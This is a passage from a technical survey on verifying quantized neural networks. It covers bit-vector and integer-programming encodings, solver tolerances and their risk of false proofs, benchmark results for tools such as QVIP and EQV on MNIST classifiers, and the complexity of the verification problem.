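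The remaining technique reuses multiplications. One input often feeds many neurons, and low-bit weights frequently repeat. In a 6-bit network with 64 neurons in the first hidden layer, each pixel has 64 outgoing weights, which can take only 64 possible values. The program sorts these weights by size and tries to derive each product from an earlier one. It reuses the earlier product if the weight is the same, negates it if only the sign differs, and shifts it if the weight is larger by a factor that is a power of two. For example, if the formula already contains 3x, the program gets 6x by shifting 3x one bit to the left.

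The test network had the same layer sizes as the earlier MNIST classifier, with 52,650 parameters, and was trained with quantization-aware training at 6 bits. The baseline was the original encoding with balanced sums. The researchers ran it in Boolector with two SAT solvers, the older Lingeling and the newer CaDiCaL, and used CaDiCaL for their own version.

| Attack radius | Baseline, Lingeling | Baseline, CaDiCaL | Improved encoding, CaDiCaL |
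|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 (63.6%) | 92 (92.9%) | 99 (100%) |
| 2 | 0 (0%) | 20 (20.2%) | 94 (94.9%) |
| 3 | 0 (0%) | 2 (2.1%) | 71 (74.0%) |
| 4 | 0 (0%) | 1 (1.0%) | 54 (55.7%) |

Changing only the SAT solver raised the number of solved instances at radius 1 from 63 to 92, which was much of the gain at that radius. At larger radii, most of the gain came from the improved encoding. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images in the same format, the improved encoding solved 87.4% of instances at radius 1 and 40.9% at radius 4, compared with 50.6% and none for the baseline with CaDiCaL.

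Henzinger and colleagues report a speed-up of up to three orders of magnitude. On MNIST, the median time fell from 8,803 seconds for the baseline with Lingeling to 5 seconds for the improved encoding with CaDiCaL. With CaDiCaL in both versions, the median fell from 2,798 seconds to 5, a factor of about 560, and the mean fell from 3,931 seconds to 90, a factor of about 44. These figures exclude instances that timed out. The improved version solved many instances that the baseline could not, so its averages include harder cases and the comparison probably understates the gain.

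The researchers also switched off one technique at a time and repeated the MNIST tests:

| Version | Solved, of 391 | Total time on solved instances |
|---|---|---|
| All techniques | 318 | 7.9 h |
| No reuse of multiplications | 316 | 7.7 h |
| No minimal widths | 315 | 5.1 h |
| No intervals | 107 | 126.0 h |
| No removal of dead branches | 88 | 83.2 h |

Removing dead branches helped the most. Without minimal word widths, the solver finished only three fewer instances and took less time in total. The CaDiCaL baseline, which uses none of the techniques, solved 115 instances, compared with 88 for the solver without branch removal. If the time limits were the same, minimal word widths and reused products reduced the number of instances solved when used without branch removal. The researchers suspect that these two techniques create extra links between words, which hinder the fast search that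 Boolector tries before bit-blasting.

The importance of dead branches may also explain why success depends so strongly on the attack radius. A larger radius widens every interval, so more neurons may or may not reach a clipping limit, and the solver has to consider both cases for each. The same paper proves that the general problem is PSPACE-hard, as a later section explains. The integer-programming tools in the next section are faster in practice.

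### Fixed-point arithmetic as a theory of its own

In the encodings above, researchers translate every fixed-point operation into shifts and integer operations by hand, which leaves room for mistakes like the one about rounding. *An SMT Theory of Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (Baranowski, He et al., 2020) proposes making fixed-point numbers a built-in type of SMT formulas. A user declares the total number of bits and the number of fractional bits, then chooses for each operation whether to round up or down and whether an overflowing result stops at the nearest representable value or wraps around.

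The theory also specifies that rounding comes before wrapping, as in typical fixed-point implementations, because rounding can push a result out of range. For example, an unsigned format with three bits, two of them fractional, has a largest value of 7/4. If the exact result is 7.5/4, rounding up gives 8/4, which wraps around to 0. Wrapping first would leave 7.5/4 unchanged, and rounding up would then give 8/4, which the format cannot represent.

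Two of its conventions matter for neural networks. First, a product has the same format as its factors, so a plain translation of a neuron would round every product. Most deployed networks round only the finished sum, so to model them the user must first convert the numbers to a wider format. Second, it has only two rounding modes, and the user has to build rounding toward zero and rounding to the nearest value from those.

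Baranowski and colleagues solved such formulas by translating them into either bit-vectors or real arithmetic. With bit-vectors, wrapping around only requires keeping the lowest bits of a word. With real arithmetic, rounding and wrapping require conversions to integers and remainders, which are difficult for solvers. On 218 problems adapted from floating-point benchmarks, each in four versions, the bit-vector translation usually led to fewer timeouts and crashes. The real-arithmetic translation did comparatively better when overflowing values were capped at the limit. The researchers also applied the theory to quantized networks, but Henzinger and colleagues describe the solvers as prototypes that could handle only networks of limited size.

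### Checking the C code

A quantized network on a small device is often a C program, so a verifier for C programs can analyze it. Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, analyze such programs with ESBMC, a bounded model checker for C (Gadelha, Menezes and colleagues, 2020, *ESBMC*). A bounded model checker encodes every possible execution of a program, up to a limited number of steps, in an SMT formula. The program for a feed-forward network always runs the same number of steps, so the limit can be set high enough to cover every execution in full.

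The user gives the inputs unspecified values and adds assumptions that restrict them and assertions that state the property. For the example neuron, these include `assume(x1 >= 101 && x1 <= 103)` and `assert(y <= 40)`. Before running ESBMC, Sena and colleagues replace each floating-point addition and multiplication in the program with a function that computes the fixed-point result. ESBMC then looks for an execution that meets every assumption and violates the assertion. The check therefore applies to an adapted C program, not the machine code on the device. The method covers only sequential code, and the fixed-point functions round each product separately.

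In one paper's introductory example, a network computes ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 4x₂), and its output must be at least 2.7 for the inputs 0.749 and 0.498. Over the real numbers, the output is 2.745. With six fractional bits and the inputs rounded down to 47/64 and 31/64, the output drops to about 2.69, which violates the property. Rounding the inputs to the nearest value instead gives 48/64 and 32/64, and the output is 2.75, which satisfies the property.

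Working with C code makes it possible to use ordinary software verification techniques. Frama-C, an analysis tool for C programs, computes an interval for each variable, and the researchers add these intervals to the code as assumptions. This made some proofs up to a hundred times faster but did not speed up the search for counterexamples. It also makes the proofs depend on Frama-C, because an interval that is too narrow would exclude real executions from the search. Without algebraic simplification, ESBMC exhausted 128 GB of memory on every property. The simplifier also reorders long sums, so the choice between a linear and a balanced layout in the C code made almost no difference.

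ESBMC can pass its formulas to different solvers, and Sena and colleagues compared four of them on two small networks, one that classified iris flowers from four measurements and one that recognized vowels in images of 5 × 5 pixels. Bitwuzla, a newer bit-vector solver, took almost the same time as Boolector. Yices was faster than both, sometimes by a factor of a hundred, and Z3 was by far the slowest. Giacobbe and colleagues found a different ranking in their tests on MNIST, where Yices2 timed out and Boolector returned answers. Besides bit-vectors, ESBMC's formulas use a logic of arrays and unspecified functions that Yices handles particularly well, so the best solver seems to depend on how a tool writes its formulas as well as on the network.

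The effect of precision was also weaker than in the MNIST experiment. Verification time tended to rise with the number of bits up to about 15, but hardly rose between 16 and 32. Times varied by six orders of magnitude across properties, so other factors, such as the size of the input region, probably matter more than precision in networks this small.

The most demanding test used ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. ESBMC and Neurify, a verifier for real-valued networks, both proved one safety property for all 45, while Marabou timed out on 13. When Neurify was limited to one processor thread, ESBMC was faster on 24 of the networks. However, ESBMC checked fixed-point versions of the networks, which compute different functions from the ones the other tools checked. Each fixed-point number had 32 bits, but 28 were needed for the sign and whole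 part to avoid overflow. That left four bits for the fraction, so every value was a multiple of 1/16, much coarser than in the original networks.

ESBMC can also handle curved activation functions, such as the sigmoid, which the encodings for ReLU networks do not cover. Sena and colleagues replace the function with a table of precomputed values. To keep the error below ε on an interval of length L, where the slope is at most λ, the table needs at least 1 + Lλ/ε entries. For the sigmoid between −20 and 20, with a maximum slope of 0.25 and an error of 0.01, that is 1,001 entries. The choice of table can change the verdict. For one property of the vowel network, ESBMC found a counterexample with a coarse table but proved the property with a finer one. The researchers could check counterexamples by running the original function, but they had no such check for proofs and acknowledge that some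 could be wrong. A proof obtained this way is bit-precise only if the device uses the same table.

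## How is a quantized network checked with integer programming?

An integer linear program represents each neuron's value with a whole-number variable instead of a row of bits, and links these variables with linear equations and inequalities. As in a bit-vector formula, some constraints negate the property, so any solution is a counterexample.

A neuron's weighted sum is already linear, so the difficulty lies in rounding and clipping. As the rescaled sum rises from 33.5 towards 34.5, the output stays at 34, then jumps to 35 at 34.5. No single linear equation can describe these steps, but two linear inequalities can if the output must be a whole number.

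### Rounding as two inequalities

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, present a tool called EQV that uses such a pair. If u is the rescaled sum and y the rounded output, the constraints are

y − u ≤ 0.5 and u − y ≤ 0.5 − ε.

Together they confine y to the interval from u − 0.5 + ε to u + 0.5. Without the small constant ε, when u is exactly halfway between two whole numbers, the interval would contain both. Adding ε excludes the lower one. The constraint uses ε because ILP solvers usually don't support strict inequalities such as u − y < 0.5.

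The right ε depends on the values that u can take. Suppose u = 0.3x, where x is a whole number from 0 to 20. Then u is always a multiple of 0.1, and ε = 0.1 gives exactly one y for every x:

| x | u | Interval for y | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.1 | 1.7 to 2.6 | 2 |
| 8 | 2.4 | 2.0 to 2.9 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.7 | 2.3 to 3.2 | 3 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 4.1 to 5.0 | 5 |

With ε = 0.2, the interval for x = 8 would run from 2.1 to 2.9 and contain no whole number. The program would then have no solution with x = 8 or x = 18. If one of these inputs were the only counterexample, the solver would report a false property as proved. A smaller ε, such as 0.001, avoids this problem here as long as the solver computes exactly.

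Huang and colleagues point out that the sum before rescaling is an integer, so a suitable ε can be calculated from the rescaling factor. With a factor of 1/128, u is a multiple of 1/128 and ε can be as large as 1/128. PyTorch's factor is the product of two scales divided by a third, which is rarely such a simple fraction. A neuron with 784 inputs can have tens of millions of possible sums. With an irregular factor, some rescaled sums may fall less than a ten-millionth below a halfway point, and an exact ε would have to be smaller than that gap.

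### Halfway values in PyTorch

At x = 15, the constraints round 4.5 up to 5, but PyTorch rounds it to 4. According to PyTorch's documentation, *torch.round* rounds a halfway value to the even neighbour. The function reproduced in Supermodel Tools' *quantize_val Class*, which converts a floating-point value to a quantized integer, follows the same rule by default. So does the version that processes several values at once, in a PyTorch source file hosted by Gemfury. The two rules give different results only when the lower neighbour of a halfway value is even. At x = 5, where u is 1.5, both give 2.

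How often this matters depends on the rescaling factor. With a factor of 1/128, one sum in 128 falls exactly halfway between two integers. A sum of 4160 gives 32.5, which the constraints round to 33 and the even rule rounds to 32. PyTorch normally derives its scales from sample data, so its factors are irregular and exact halfway values are very unlikely. However, if the processor computes the product in float32, rounding the product can create a halfway value. Near 4.5, neighbouring float32 numbers are about 5 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so any product within half that distance of 4.5 becomes exactly 4.5. A proof must account for this even though it is rare for any one input, because the proof has to cover every input.

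A cautious encoding can allow for both rounding rules. Setting ε to zero lets the solver use either neighbour of a halfway value, so a proof holds whichever one the hardware produces. Adding a small margin to the right-hand side of both inequalities also accounts for the rounding of the product. The solver may then find a false counterexample, but running the network on it will show that it is false.

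An exact encoding of the even rule must also account for whether the zero point is added before or after rounding, which makes no difference if halfway values always round up. The formula in EQV adds it before rounding, while the code hosted by Gemfury adds it afterwards. With a zero point of 1, rounding 4.5 first gives 4 + 1 = 5, but adding first gives 5.5, which rounds to 6 under the even rule.

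### Clipping with a large constant

Clipping to the range from 0 to 255 consists of a maximum and a minimum, min(255, max(0, y)). To express z = max(p, q), the usual method introduces a variable b that can only be 0 or 1, and a large constant M:

z ≥ p, z ≥ q, z ≤ p + M(1 − b), z ≤ q + Mb.

If b is 1, the third constraint forces z to equal p, and the fourth is too loose to have any effect. If b is 0, z equals q. With a bias of −0.60, the example neuron's rescaled sum was about −11, so p = −11 and q = 0. Setting b to 1 would require z to be at most −11 and at least 0, which is impossible, so the solver must set b to 0, which makes z equal to 0. EQV's encoding uses two such variables that add up to 1, which has the same effect. For a minimum, the inequalities are reversed.

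This is the big-M method, and M has to be larger than any possible difference between p and q. If M is 100, p is 283 and q is 0, neither value of b satisfies the constraints, so the program excludes that input, just as it does when ε is too large. Some solvers, including Gurobi and CPLEX, also offer indicator constraints, which apply only when b has a given value and need no M.

Combining layers reduces the number of these variables. PyTorch can merge the ReLU with the clipping step by raising the lower limit to the zero point. With a zero point of 50, for example, the layer clips values to between 50 and 255. Huang and colleagues encode the merged step, which removes one maximum operation per neuron. They also fold batch normalization into the weights before writing the constraints.

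### Three encodings

Zhang and colleagues published the first ILP encoding for networks with multi-bit numbers, in the tool QVIP. It uses one binary variable for each possible output of a neuron, so a 6-bit neuron has 64 variables, exactly one of which is 1. One neuron in their small example network computes (9x₁ − 20x₂)/16. For the inputs 10 and 2 this is 3.125, which lies between 2.5 and 3.5, so the variable for the output 3 is 1 and the rest are 0.

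Each neuron needs only four constraints, however many steps it has. The first makes the binary variables add up to 1, the second computes the output from them, and the other two keep the neuron's sum within the limits of the chosen step. The weakness is the number of variables, since an 8-bit neuron may need 256. QVIP therefore uses bound propagation to remove steps that no permitted input can reach. With an attack radius of 4 around those two inputs, the neuron's output lies between 0 and 8, so only nine variables remain.

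Linear constraints can also describe other sets of inputs. Zhang and colleagues show how to encode an attacker who can change up to r pixels by any amount, or all pixels as long as the changes add up to at most r. If the attack radius is measured by straight-line distance between images, the constraint contains squares, which Gurobi can also handle. For the negated property, Zhang and colleagues use one binary variable per rival class and require at least one to be 1.

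*An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks* (Mistry, Saha and Biswas, 2022) models hardware that rounds down after a right shift. It requires the rounded integer y to satisfy y ≤ u and y ≥ u − c, where u is the value before rounding and c is a constant slightly less than 1. For example, shifting 55 right by two places divides it by 4, so u = 13.75. With c = 0.75, y must lie between 13 and 13.75, so it is 13. With a smaller c, no integer would satisfy both constraints.

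Their encoding also allows each neuron to have its own fixed-point format. Before adding values in different formats, it converts them to the format with the fewest fractional bits, which requires another rounding step for each value that changes format. It clips sums that exceed the range to the nearest limit. Wraparound, which bit-vectors handle naturally, would be difficult to express in an integer program. The formula for the limits gives −128 and 127 for an 8-bit number, but the worked examples clip at −256 and 255, the range of a 9-bit number, so anyone reimplementing the method needs to check which limits to use.

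EQV is designed for the scales and zero points used by PyTorch and TensorFlow, which the other two do not support directly. Its published formula adds the bias after rescaling, whereas the scheme of Jacob and colleagues adds it to the accumulator before rescaling. The results agree only if the program keeps the fractional part of the rescaled bias.

| | QVIP | Mistry and colleagues | EQV |
|---|---|---|---|
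| Number format | Fixed-point | Fixed-point, can differ between neurons | Scale and zero point |
| Rounding | To nearest, halfway values up | Down | To nearest, halfway values up |
| Variables to round one 8-bit output | Up to 256 binary | 1 integer | 1 integer |

### Two ways to avoid the full search

Solving the integer program is the slowest part of EQV, so Huang and colleagues combine it with two faster methods. One is bound propagation, which they extended to rounding and clipping in the verifier Marabou. Rounding widens the bounds by at most half a step on each side. For clipping, they use the identity

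min(255, max(0, p)) = 255 − ReLU(255 − ReLU(p)).

For p = 283, the inner ReLU leaves 283, the outer one turns −28 into 0, and the result is 255. For p = 34, the result is 255 − 221 = 34. Existing verifiers have well-developed methods for bounding ReLUs, which this form lets us apply to quantized networks. If the bounds prove the property, the ILP solver isn't needed. If not, they still narrow the range of every variable and show which neurons always stay on the same side of a ReLU.

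The other method searches for counterexamples with projected gradient descent, a gradient-based attack that keeps the image within the attack radius. Huang and colleagues take seven steps, each one seventh of the radius. PyTorch provides no gradients for quantized networks, so they build a floating-point copy and replace each rounding operation with

Round(x) + x − detach(x),

where detach(x) has the value of x but counts as a constant when the program computes slopes. The last two terms cancel, so the value is Round(x), but the slope is 1. Leaving out the rounding would also give a slope of 1, but later layers would compute their gradients from the wrong values, and the errors would build up.

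### Results for QVIP

Zhang and colleagues tested QVIP on 13 networks with between 858 and 894 neurons, including the inputs. All but one classify MNIST digits, and the other classifies Fashion-MNIST images. Their weights have 4, 6, 8 or 10 bits. For the comparison with the bit-vector tool of Henzinger and colleagues, they used 6-bit networks and a limit of two hours per instance. With both tools limited to one processor thread, these are the shares of instances solved on three of the networks:

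| Hidden layers | Tool | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 | Radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Bit-vector | 100% | 93.9% | 72.9% | 54.6% |
| 64 | QVIP | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | Bit-vector | 83.7% | 22% | 4.2% | 0% |
| 100 | QVIP | 100% | 97% | 94.8% | 80.8% |
| 64 and 32 | Bit-vector | 42% | 6.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 64 and 32 | QVIP | 98% | 85.7% | 43.8% | 20.4% |

Zhang and colleagues report that QVIP was two orders of magnitude faster on instances that both tools solved. The speedup ranged from about 24 to almost 3,900 times, depending on the network and radius, with a median of about 400. They suspect that the many if-then-else operations in the bit-vector formulas slow the SMT solver down. On one Fashion-MNIST image, neither tool found an answer within 24 hours.

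The bit-vector solver's running time roughly doubled with each added bit, but QVIP did not slow down steadily as bits were added. On the network with two hidden layers and a radius of 6, QVIP with 28 threads solved 26% of the instances at 4 bits, 4% at 6 bits, and all of them at 8 and 10 bits, where it took about a second or less on average. Instances were hardest when the radius was close to the largest one at which the network is still robust. The networks with more bits were robust at larger radii, so most of the 8- and 10-bit instances were probably far from that limit.

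This adds to the evidence that fewer bits can weaken robustness, and unlike results from gradient attacks, it does not depend on an attack's strength. QVIP can also find the largest radius at which an image is robust by testing a series of radii and narrowing the range each time. On the network with 64 hidden neurons, this radius averaged 5 at 4 bits and 9 at 6 bits. However, QVIP finished the calculation for only 59 of the 100 images at 4 bits and 68 at 6 bits, and each network was trained separately, so part of the difference may come from training.

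Mistry and colleagues also report that their method solved significantly more instances than two bit-vector methods on most benchmarks, and took about a tenth of the time on instances both approaches solved. Their test networks include one with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each, or 1,306 neurons counting inputs and outputs.

### Results for EQV

Huang and colleagues tested EQV on seven MNIST classifiers that they quantized with PyTorch's default post-training method. The largest has 1,818 neurons, including two hidden layers of 512 each. It is more than twice as large as the networks tested with QVIP but only about 1.4 times the size of the one tested by Mistry and colleagues, so the paper's claim that EQV scales to networks more than twice as large as those in earlier work does not hold for all earlier work.

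One experiment compared EQV with its ILP encoding used alone on 100 images, with a limit of 300 seconds each. At radius 4, EQV reduced timeouts from 97 to 15 on the largest network and from 94 to 0 on a small convolutional network. Total time for the convolutional network fell by a factor of about 137, and the real speedup is probably larger because each timeout counted as only 300 seconds.

Bound propagation worked best at small radii, and the search for counterexamples at large ones. In between, many instances remained undecided. These are the shares without an answer after 30 minutes:

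| Network | Radius 4 | Radius 8 | Radius 12 | Radius 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 100 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 8% |
| Two of 100 | 3% | 16% | 37% | 34% |
| Three of 100 | 4% | 49% | 70% | 54% |
| Two of 256 | 8% | 51% | 72% | 49% |
| Two of 512 | 11% | 82% | 92% | 78% |
| Convolutional, 4 channels | 0% | 1% | 3% | 0% |
| Convolutional, 2 channels | 0% | 1% | 7% | 8% |

On the largest network, EQV proved 88% of the images robust at radius 4 but only 16% at radius 8. Running the ILP solver and bound propagation on 20 threads improved efficiency by less than 10%.

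Huang and colleagues also compared EQV with QVIP on the network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons. At a radius of 4, QVIP timed out on 30 of 100 images and EQV on none. They offer this comparison only for reference, because QVIP can't model PyTorch's arithmetic and the two tools therefore checked networks with different weights and calculations. In QVIP's own evaluation, it solved all 98 instances for an 8-bit network with the same layer sizes and radius, in an average of 0.26 seconds on 28 threads. How a network was trained and quantized may therefore matter as much as the choice of encoding.

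Huang and colleagues also counted how often an image's robustness changed when they quantized the network, but these counts are weak evidence about the effect of quantization. For the convolutional network with 4 channels at radius 8, 23 images changed from robust to vulnerable and 19 changed the other way. The quantized network was vulnerable on 33 of 100 images, so the original must have been vulnerable on about 29. With those totals, about 23 and 19 changes would be expected if the two results for each image were unrelated. A network and its 8-bit version normally behave much more alike, so the counts may come from a mismatch between the images used for the two networks.

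### Can the solver's answer be trusted?

All three tools use Gurobi, and Mistry and colleagues note that such solvers do all arithmetic in floating point. By default, Gurobi accepts a solution that violates a constraint by up to 10⁻⁶, and it treats a value within 10⁻⁵ of a whole number as whole. Gurobi may therefore not enforce an encoding exactly, even if the encoding is mathematically exact.

This can happen with the constant c in the encoding by Mistry and colleagues. For B-bit numbers, they recommend c = 1 − 2⁻²ᴮ, which is valid for every shift in the network. At 10 bits, this value differs from 1 by only 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is less than the solver's tolerance. If u is exactly 13, the solver may then accept 12 as the rounded value. Mistry and colleagues consider precision problems unlikely because a floating-point variable can store c when B is small, but this doesn't account for the solver's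 tolerance. Choosing c separately for each shift allows a wider gap between c and 1. For a shift of four places, c can be 15/16.

The big-M constraints have a similar weakness. If M is a million, a value of 10⁻⁵ for b counts as zero but loosens the constraint by 10 units, so a neuron could exceed its clipping limit. Bound propagation reduces this error by allowing a much smaller M.

Such errors can produce a false counterexample by letting the solver accept values that the network cannot produce. Running the network exposes the error but leaves the property undecided. A false proof is more dangerous because it gives no input to test. Rounding errors can cause one by making the solver discard part of the search space that contains a real counterexample. Zombori and colleagues showed that this is possible with MIPVerify, though they used a weight of 2⁵⁴, far outside the range of an 8-bit network.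 Raising ε above the solver's tolerance can also cause a false proof by removing inputs from the integer program. With PyTorch's irregular factors, there may be no ε that is both large enough for the solver and small enough to keep every input.

For a factor of 1/128, there is an easy way around this. If s is the accumulator's value, multiplying both rounding constraints by 128 gives

128y − s ≤ 64 and s − 128y ≤ 63.

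All the coefficients are now whole numbers, and the gap between neighbouring values is 1 instead of 1/128, far above the tolerance. This reduces the risk of a solver mistake but doesn't rule one out. Zhang and colleagues discuss several threats to the validity of their results, but not the solver's arithmetic.

An exact solver avoids the problem by using fractions wherever a rounding error could affect the answer. The open-source solver SCIP has a version that does this, but exact arithmetic is generally slower. Another option is a certificate, which records the steps of a proof so that a much simpler program can check them with exact arithmetic. In VIPR, a certificate format for integer programs, each step combines earlier inequalities, uses the fact that a variable must be an integer, or splits the problem into cases.

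A certificate for the example neuron would be short. In the first section, its accumulator was at most 4381 for the permitted inputs. The first constraint above then gives 128y ≤ 4445, so y is at most about 34.7. Since y is a whole number, it is at most 34, which contradicts the negated property that y exceeds 40. A certificate for a trained network may contain millions of steps, but it can be checked without trusting the solver. It proves a result only about the integer program, so the encoding must match the deployed network for the result to apply there.

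Bit-vector methods are slower, but they represent integers exactly, so they need neither tolerances nor ε. Many modern SAT solvers can also produce a proof that a separate program checks. A fully checked result would also require checking the translation from bit-vector formulas to Boolean clauses.

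## How hard is the verification problem in theory?

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of their description. For verification, the description consists of the network and the property. Three classes matter here:

| Class | Problems it contains |
|---|---|
| NP | Every "yes" answer has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that is at most a fixed power of the description's length |
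| PSPACE | A program can find the answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes |
| NEXPTIME | As for NP, but the certificate and the time to check it can be exponentially long |

Each class contains the ones above it. Some problems in NEXPTIME are provably outside NP, but no one knows whether PSPACE is larger than NP. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time. It is complete for the class if it is also in the class. All known methods for NP-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case.

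Most of the results below concern whether a counterexample exists. The opposite question, whether the property holds, belongs to the complementary class, such as coNP. Nobody knows how to give every true property a short certificate.

### Real-valued networks

For ReLU networks over the real numbers, verification is NP-complete if the conditions on inputs and outputs are lists of linear inequalities. Several papers claimed this from 2017 onwards, but Alsmann and colleagues credit the proof to a 2021 paper by Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange.

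The proof uses an activation pattern as the certificate rather than a network input, because an arbitrary real input can have infinitely many digits. The pattern records for each ReLU whether its input is negative. This fixes whether each ReLU passes its input on or outputs zero, so the whole network is linear under that pattern. The conditions on inputs and outputs, together with the requirement that every ReLU follows the pattern, form a linear program, which a solver can decide in polynomial time.

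For example, suppose a network computes ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(2 − x) for inputs from 0 to 3, and its output must be at least 1. Two ReLUs have four patterns:

| ReLU(x − 1) | ReLU(2 − x) | Inputs with this pattern | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | None | – |
| Zero | Active | 0 ≤ x < 1 | 2 − x, which is more than 1 |
| Active | Active | 1 ≤ x ≤ 2 | 1 |
| Active | Zero | 2 < x ≤ 3 | x − 1, which is more than 1 |

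No pattern allows an output below 1, so the property holds. Checking one pattern is fast, but n ReLUs have 2ⁿ patterns. The MNIST classifier with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons has 2⁹⁶ patterns, or about 8 × 10²⁸.

Sälzer and Lange show that the problem is NP-hard by translating 3SAT into it. A 3SAT formula consists of clauses joined by "and". Each clause joins three variables or negated variables by "or", and the question is whether some choice of truth values makes the formula true. A network can compute such a formula with a few ReLUs per clause. "Not x" becomes 1 − x. For "or", the network adds the three values and caps the sum s at 1 by computing ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1). For "and", it adds the values of the n clauses and subtracts n − 1, so the result is 1 only if every clause is 1.

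The inputs must be exactly 0 or 1. To enforce this, the network can compute an additional output, 1/2 − ReLU(1/2 − x) − ReLU(x − 1/2), which the property requires to be zero. For inputs from 0 to 1, this output is zero only when x is 0 or 1. These calculations use very simple numbers, so they also work in low-precision arithmetic as long as the sums don't overflow. Verifying a quantized network is therefore also NP-hard.

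### A quantified formula as a network

Henzinger and colleagues prove the stronger result that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard if the property is a bit-vector formula. Their formulas can compare bit vectors for equality and combine them bit by bit with "and", "or" and "not". Without a network, deciding whether such a formula can be true is only NP-complete, so they attribute the additional difficulty to the network.

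The proof translates quantified Boolean formulas into verification problems. These formulas have "for every" or "there is" before each variable, and deciding whether they are true is PSPACE-complete. A small example is "for every a there is a b with a ≠ b", which is true because b can always be the opposite of a. Since b may depend on a, a full answer is a truth table that gives b for each value of a.

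The translation writes such tables as words, with one bit for each case. The two cases are a = 0 and a = 1, so the word 01 lists the values of a. The network's input is a two-bit word that holds the truth table of b. The property compares the two words bit by bit and requires them to differ in both places:

| Input (truth table of b) | Bits where it differs from 01 | Satisfies the property? |
|---|---|---|
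| 00 | 01 | No |
| 01 | 00 | No |
| 10 | 11 | Yes |
| 11 | 10 | No |

Only 10 works, meaning b is 1 when a is 0 and 0 when a is 1. With the quantifiers reversed, "there is a b such that for every a, a ≠ b" is false. Because b can't depend on a, its table has a single bit, which the network copies into both places. The only possible words are 00 and 11, and neither differs from 01 in both bits.

Each additional "for every" doubles the number of cases, so a formula with k of them needs words of 2ᵏ bits. With two such variables, the words 0101 and 0011 list their values. With 20, each word has 1,048,576 bits, but the description of the network gives only this width, which takes 21 binary digits to write. The network has at most 2k + 4 neurons for each variable. Its description therefore remains polynomial in the length of the formula, although writing out a single input would take exponentially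 many bits.

For the same reason, the description can't contain the word 01 or its longer equivalents as constants, so the network has to produce them. It starts with an additional input, which the property forces to be all ones. The property requires the leading bit to be 1 and compares the word with a copy shifted by one place, so that every 1 must be followed by another. In the example, the network shifts 11 right by one place to get 01 and by two places to get 00, then subtracts the second result from the first to get 01.

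In general, the network subtracts one shifted copy of the all-ones word from another to get a block of zeros followed by a block of ones, then copies the pattern until it fills the word. If u "for every" variables come earlier in the formula, the shifts should be 2ᵘ and 2ᵘ⁺¹ places. The published proof gives the longer shift as 2²ᵘ, but for the variable a, where u is 0, that would make both shifts one place and the result 00. This is probably a misprint, and correcting it doesn't affect the rest of the proof.

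### When the description includes the width

Word size is also central to the analysis by Alsmann and colleagues. They distinguish between a network that is already quantized and a problem that lists an unquantized network and the target arithmetic separately. When the network is already quantized, each weight fills a full word, so the description is at least as long as one word. In the other case, the description gives the word width only as a number, so a short description can specify very long words.

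They argue that both cases occur in practice. Someone who imports a trained network may receive the recommended bit width as a number, while someone who verifies a network on its own hardware works with registers of a given size. These are their results:

| Arithmetic | Linear properties | Bit-vector properties |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fractions | NP-complete | Not considered |
| Network already quantized | NP-complete | NP-complete |
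| Fixed point, width given separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Floating point, width given separately, exponent width constant | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| General floating point, width given separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard and in NEXPTIME |

For an already quantized network, the proof of membership in NP is short. The certificate is the network's input, such as an 8-bit image of 784 pixels, which takes 6,272 bits. A program checks it by running the network and evaluating the property. Rounding, clipping and bit-vector properties cause no difficulty, because the program can compute them one operation at a time.

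In the table by Alsmann and colleagues, verification with bit-vector properties stays in NP if the network is already quantized. The PSPACE result therefore requires both a bit-vector property and a bit width that the description gives only as a number. This is a narrower conclusion than the one they state, which is that the rise from NP to PSPACE comes from the richer language for properties, not from quantization.

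The proof that the fixed-point problem is in PSPACE uses an automaton that reads all input and output words together, one bit position at a time, starting with the lowest. The automaton stores only a position counter, the carries, the activation pattern and the information needed for rounding. These take little memory, so a search for a bit sequence that the automaton accepts can run in polynomial space.

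Floating-point addition breaks this scheme because the automaton must first align numbers with different exponents. It would have to store as many bits as the difference between the exponents, which can be exponential in the exponent width. If the exponent width is constant, the difference has a constant limit. This covers comparing bfloat16 with float32, which have equally wide exponents but different precision. For general floating point, the known upper bound is NEXPTIME, since a nondeterministic program can guess a full-length input and run the network on it.

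Long shifts cause the same problem in fixed-point arithmetic. In the networks of Henzinger and colleagues, the description gives the length of each shift in binary, so a short description can specify a shift of a million places. The automaton would have to store a million bits, so the PSPACE upper bound does not apply to these networks. The networks in the more recent paper have only weights, written as fractions. Shifting by a million places would require a weight whose denominator has a million digits.

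The reduction from quantified formulas therefore doesn't carry over unchanged. PSPACE-hardness should still be provable with shifts of one place, which need only a weight of 1/2. If the cases are listed in counting order, with the last "for every" variable changing fastest, each case is the previous one plus 1. The truth table of a "there is" variable may change only where an earlier "for every" variable changes. The property can check both rules by comparing each word with a copy shifted by one place.

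The automaton proof has another gap when weights have many binary digits. For example, 1/3 rounded to a million binary places is a repeating pattern that runs the full length of the word. Each bit of its product with an input can depend on many earlier bits of that input, and the proof does not show how a small set of carries can record them. The argument is clearest for weights with few binary digits.

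### Do short counterexamples survive rounding?

The table's least certain entries are the NP-completeness results for linear properties when the width is given separately. These problems are certainly NP-hard, but membership in NP requires a short certificate, and an input may be exponentially long. Alsmann and colleagues argue that a short input always exists. They use the theorem that any linear program with a solution has one with a polynomial number of digits, and apply it to the network under its activation pattern.

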